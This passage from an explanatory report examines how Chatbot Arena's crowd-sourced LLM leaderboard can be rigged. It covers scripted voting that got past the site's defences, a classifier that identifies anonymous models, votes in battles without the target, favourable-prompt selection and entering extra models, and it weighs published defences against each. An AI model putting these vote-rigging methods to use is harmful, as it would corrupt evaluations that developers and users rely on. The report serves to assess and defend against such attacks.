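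On 13 October 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal got past these defences with a simple script that sent 100 prompts to the live site, read the answers and voted. They had it vote for a tie every time to avoid contaminating the data. The site accepted the automated votes, though the Arena may have discarded them later.

It also showed how often a new model can appear. Two versions of Yi-Lightning, released two days later, together wrote 20% of the answers. If they split those answers evenly, each version appeared in up to a fifth of the battles, compared with 1.6% in the simulation by Huang and colleagues. At the higher rate, an attacker could collect 3,127 useful votes in roughly 16,000 interactions instead of 206,000. A hundred prompts is a small sample, but Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still mentioned "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" in a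 version dated April 2026. The current version mentions adjustments but doesn't give that example.

### What the changelog records

Most of the dated evidence for later defences comes from Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which begins in July 2025. Five entries affect how easily someone could manipulate a ranking:

| Date | Change | Effect the Arena reported |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Stronger filters for repeated prompts and for prompts that ask a model who it is | Removed about 10% and under 4% of votes |
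| 17 September 2025 | New filter for users with statistically anomalous voting patterns | No figures |
| 13 January 2026 | More consistent filtering of all votes; repeated-vote filter extended to text-to-image and video rankings | Minimal changes in rank |
| 10 March 2026 | Only the author of a prompt can vote on the resulting videos | No figures |
| 12 May 2026 | Votes from battles inserted into direct chats now count | More votes per day and narrower margins of error |

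The filter for repeated prompts is a mild version of the fresh-prompt rule that Huang and colleagues proposed. It counts only exact repeats, and it limits the number of battles kept per prompt only for the most frequent 0.5% of prompts. An attacker who spread 3,127 votes evenly over 200 prompts would use each one about 16 times. The Arena does not say whether that is enough to trigger the filter.

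The September 2025 filter is closest to the statistical tests in the previous section. According to Arena, it removes users whose votes are "arbitrary, rather than based on the quality of the responses". This description fits careless voters better than deliberate attackers. The Arena has not published the test, its threshold or the number of votes it removes. Huang and colleagues listed malicious-user detection as already present in January 2025, so the new filter may extend an older one.

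Careless votes can distort a ranking too. Zhao, Rush and Goyal took 55,000 real votes on 64 models and replaced 10% of them with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose from 39th to 34th, one fell from 36th to 41st and one stayed at 21st. When 10% of the votes came from attackers instead, the same models rose to 28th, 29th and 17th, respectively. All three had few votes, so their ranks were easy to change.

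It is difficult to tell careless voters from people with unusual tastes. The same researchers asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and no time limit. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the students' agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27.

The Arena made the May 2026 change to collect more votes. Since March it had been turning 10% of direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model, into battles between two random models. The extra honest votes dilute dishonest ones. But the Arena found that these voters favoured models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with, and it had to correct the scores for this bias.

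### Logins and published votes

In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* listed Sybil attacks, in which one person acts through many accounts, as an ongoing concern and included plans for "optional user login systems". No changelog entry up to 26 October 2026 mentions a login or a CAPTCHA, though the Arena home page offered free sign-up in November 2026. Neither the current policy nor the FAQ requires an account for a vote to count, and the Arena tells visitors in the FAQ to cast as many votes as they like.

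If logging in is optional, an attacker can stay logged out, and the price of an account no longer matters. The attacker then needs only enough IP addresses to stay under the daily limit, if that limit still applies. The Arena's 2026 policies, unlike its 2025 policy, have no section on security. Keeping thresholds secret makes sense because attackers would use them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how strong the defences are.

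The Arena has also changed how much voting data it publishes. LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce the rankings. By April 2026 the Arena policy promised only "a fraction" of the data. Full release would have ruled out publishing slightly false scores as a defence, because an attacker could have computed the true ones. Partial release still weakens that defence, because an attacker can estimate the true scores from a sample. If the Arena published a tenth of its votes, a model with 43,000 battles would have about 4,300 in the sample, enough to estimate its score with a standard error of about five points. Researchers looking for suspicious votes would lack the other nine-tenths of the data.

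### Votes in battles without the target

Huang and colleagues' attacker ignores most battles because the target model isn't in them. Min and colleagues showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that those battles are useful to an attacker too. They told the Arena about the problem in September 2024.

A vote between two other models can move the target because the Arena fits all scores together. The Bradley-Terry fit chooses strengths so that every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. For a target A that has fought n_j battles against each opponent j:

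Σ n_j × P(A beats j) = number of battles A has won

If votes elsewhere raise the score of an opponent, C, the predicted chance that the target, A, beats C falls, and the left side becomes too small. The regression raises A's score to restore the balance, because A's past wins over C are now wins over a higher-rated opponent.

An attacker can also vote against the models ranked just above the target. If 129 models are equally likely to be drawn, the target appears in 1.6% of battles, while at least one of the ten models above it appears in 15%. Each of those ten loses points about as fast as the target gains them, so voting in both kinds of battle closes the gaps about twice as fast as voting only for the target.

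Simulations by Min and colleagues fit this estimate. They used about 1.7 million real votes and assumed that the attacker knew every model's name. With 20,000 battles, voting only when the target model appeared raised it by four places on average, while voting in all battles raised it by about ten. When the target never appeared, voting in all battles still raised it by five or six places.

One version of the attack needs the full voting record. Before each vote, the attacker recomputes the scores for every possible choice and picks the choice that most improves the target's position relative to the model above it. The other version needs only the public scores. The attacker estimates how each possible result would change the two models' ratings, as if the battle were a rated chess game, and picks the result that gives the target the best predicted odds against both. When the target is not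 in the battle, that usually means voting against whichever model is closer to it in score.

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise 25 models. It was right 79% of the time on unfamiliar prompts. It also correctly identified the model behind 328 of 360 answers collected from three models on the Arena. In a simulation with those 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the attack raised a model five places on average with access to the voting record and three without it. Withholding votes from the public weakens this attack but does not stop it.

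The abstract refers to "hundreds" of rigged votes, but the average gain of ten places took 20,000. An attacker who voted only when the target model appeared would have cast only about 310 votes in the same number of battles. The wider attack needs fewer prompts for the same gain, but more votes. With a limit of 20 votes per account, it would need 1,000 accounts, compared with 16 for the narrower attack. A limit on prompts would affect both attackers equally.

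### How three defences performed

Min and colleagues also tested defences, starting with a rule that suspended users who made the same passive choice, such as abstaining, many times in a row. Even when the rule allowed 100 repetitions, it removed 80% of the gain from the target-only attack, but it has no effect on an attacker who votes in every battle.

They then tried the likelihood test from Huang and colleagues, which flags voters who often go against the majority. It detected the version of the wider attack that uses the full voting record. But when the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its gain. The version that uses only public scores was hard to detect even without these normal votes.

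The last defence discards individual votes that contradict a strong prediction, so it can be applied even when an attacker uses many accounts. When the existing scores gave one model more than a 70% chance of winning, the filter deleted any vote for its opponent, but the attack still gained six or seven places. The filter would also delete honest votes. If a model wins 75% of its battles against a weaker one, the filter would remove all its defeats and make it appear to win every time.

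Fleisig and colleagues tried voting attacks on a smaller set of about 100,000 votes and 55 models. With up to 10,000 added votes, an attack that recomputed the scores for each vote lifted models by as many as 20 places. A much simpler attack, which voted for the target when it appeared and otherwise for the weaker model, lifted them by up to 15 places. It also put 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the slower method. But the likelihood test is designed to catch voters who nearly always prefer the weaker model's answer.

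### Honest votes on chosen prompts

An attacker can promote a model without identifying it or lying about which answer is better, by choosing prompts that the model handles well. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, someone who writes only in Hungarian and always votes for the better answer will tend to vote for it.

For example, suppose a model has won 5,000 of 10,000 battles against equal opponents. If it then fights 1,000 battles in a language where honest voters prefer it 70% of the time, it will have won 5,700 of 11,000, and its rating will rise by about 13 points. Winning all 1,000 through dishonest votes would add about 32 points. The honest method is weaker, but tests for dishonest voting will not detect it because the votes are honest.

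Fleisig and colleagues found that favourable prompts could raise a model by up to 15 places, and that 500 such prompts were enough to cause some change in rank. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones.

These figures may be too high because the researchers copied existing battles instead of collecting new ones. They copied battles in each model's best language, which could have as few as 20 on record. If a model had won a handful of Scots battles by luck, thousands of copies would repeat those lucky wins. However, the researchers still found rises of up to 14 places when they sorted prompts by broader traits, such as mathematics or creativity. A surge of mathematical prompts would also be harder to notice than a surge of Scots prompts.

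Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. That would stop a large number of Hungarian prompts from dominating the total. But it would also give a language with 200 battles as much influence as English, so a few dishonest votes in that language could move the ranking.

### Extra models

Developers can also influence a ranking by entering extra models. Suppose A usually beats C, and C usually beats A's rival B. Every copy of C on the leaderboard gives A more wins and B more losses. This can shift the ranking because a model can do better against some opponents than its score predicts. If a single strength fully described each model, extra opponents would make the scores more precise without systematically favouring anyone.

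Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of the most helpful model, which raised other models by up to 15 places, though rises of one to seven were more typical. Adding copies and then choosing favourable prompts raised one model by 45 places on a list of 55, but only nine models rose by more than ten.

The Arena accepts only publicly available models from their original developers. This makes exact copies harder to enter, but a company can still release several similar models. Removing a model from the list does not erase its influence, because the Arena still uses its battles against listed models to estimate scores. Developers may also test several unreleased variants, which the Arena says is open to all of them. This is a separate problem that involves no dishonest votes.

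As a defence, Fleisig and colleagues propose giving more weight to wins by strong models. They rank the models by win rate and give the model in place r a weight of 1/r, which they can blend with the usual equal weights:

weight = (1 − β) + β/r

With β at 0, every win counts equally, and with β at 1, a win by the tenth-placed model counts a tenth as much as a win by the leader. Raising β therefore gives copies of a middling model less influence. The method cut the largest rise achieved by adding models from 15 places to eight, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The researchers had not yet tested the method against the other attacks.

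### From 100,000 votes to nine million

All these gains come from simulations on past votes, and most of the datasets were far smaller than today's text leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. This is because scores depend on the ratio of wins to losses.

In the dataset Fleisig and colleagues used, fewer than 2,000 votes, under 2% of the total, were enough to raise a model two or three places. The same share of the 9.24 million votes on the text leaderboard would be about 185,000. The number needed for a given model could be much lower, because models just below a group with close scores were the easiest to move, and scores at the top of the text leaderboard are very close. Specialised rankings, such as those for coding and search, are more exposed because they have fewer votes.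 Fleisig and colleagues estimate around 100,000, close to the size of their dataset.

### Evidence of real attacks

In a January 2025 note printed in Huang and colleagues' paper, the Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

A Reddit user claimed to have manipulated Chatbot Arena votes to win bets on the ranking. Other users put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000. According to people who quoted the platform's reply, it said that a Python script would not be enough to beat its protections and that attackers might not notice when it filtered out their votes. Critics objected that it never said it had found and blocked this person's votes. The post later disappeared, and one user said the platform had requested its removal.

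The claim remains unverified. Winning the bets would not prove it, because the chosen company might have come first anyway. If the Arena silently discards votes, the person who cast them cannot tell whether they counted.

A better-documented case of a bet paying out on a false ranking comes from music. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a post by Castle, a security company with an interest in the subject, describes how a song briefly topped Spotify's US chart in June 2026. Kalshi traders had put the singer's chance of reaching number one that month at about 2.5%. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already paid out on the original chart. Nobody has shown publicly that a bettor bought the streams.
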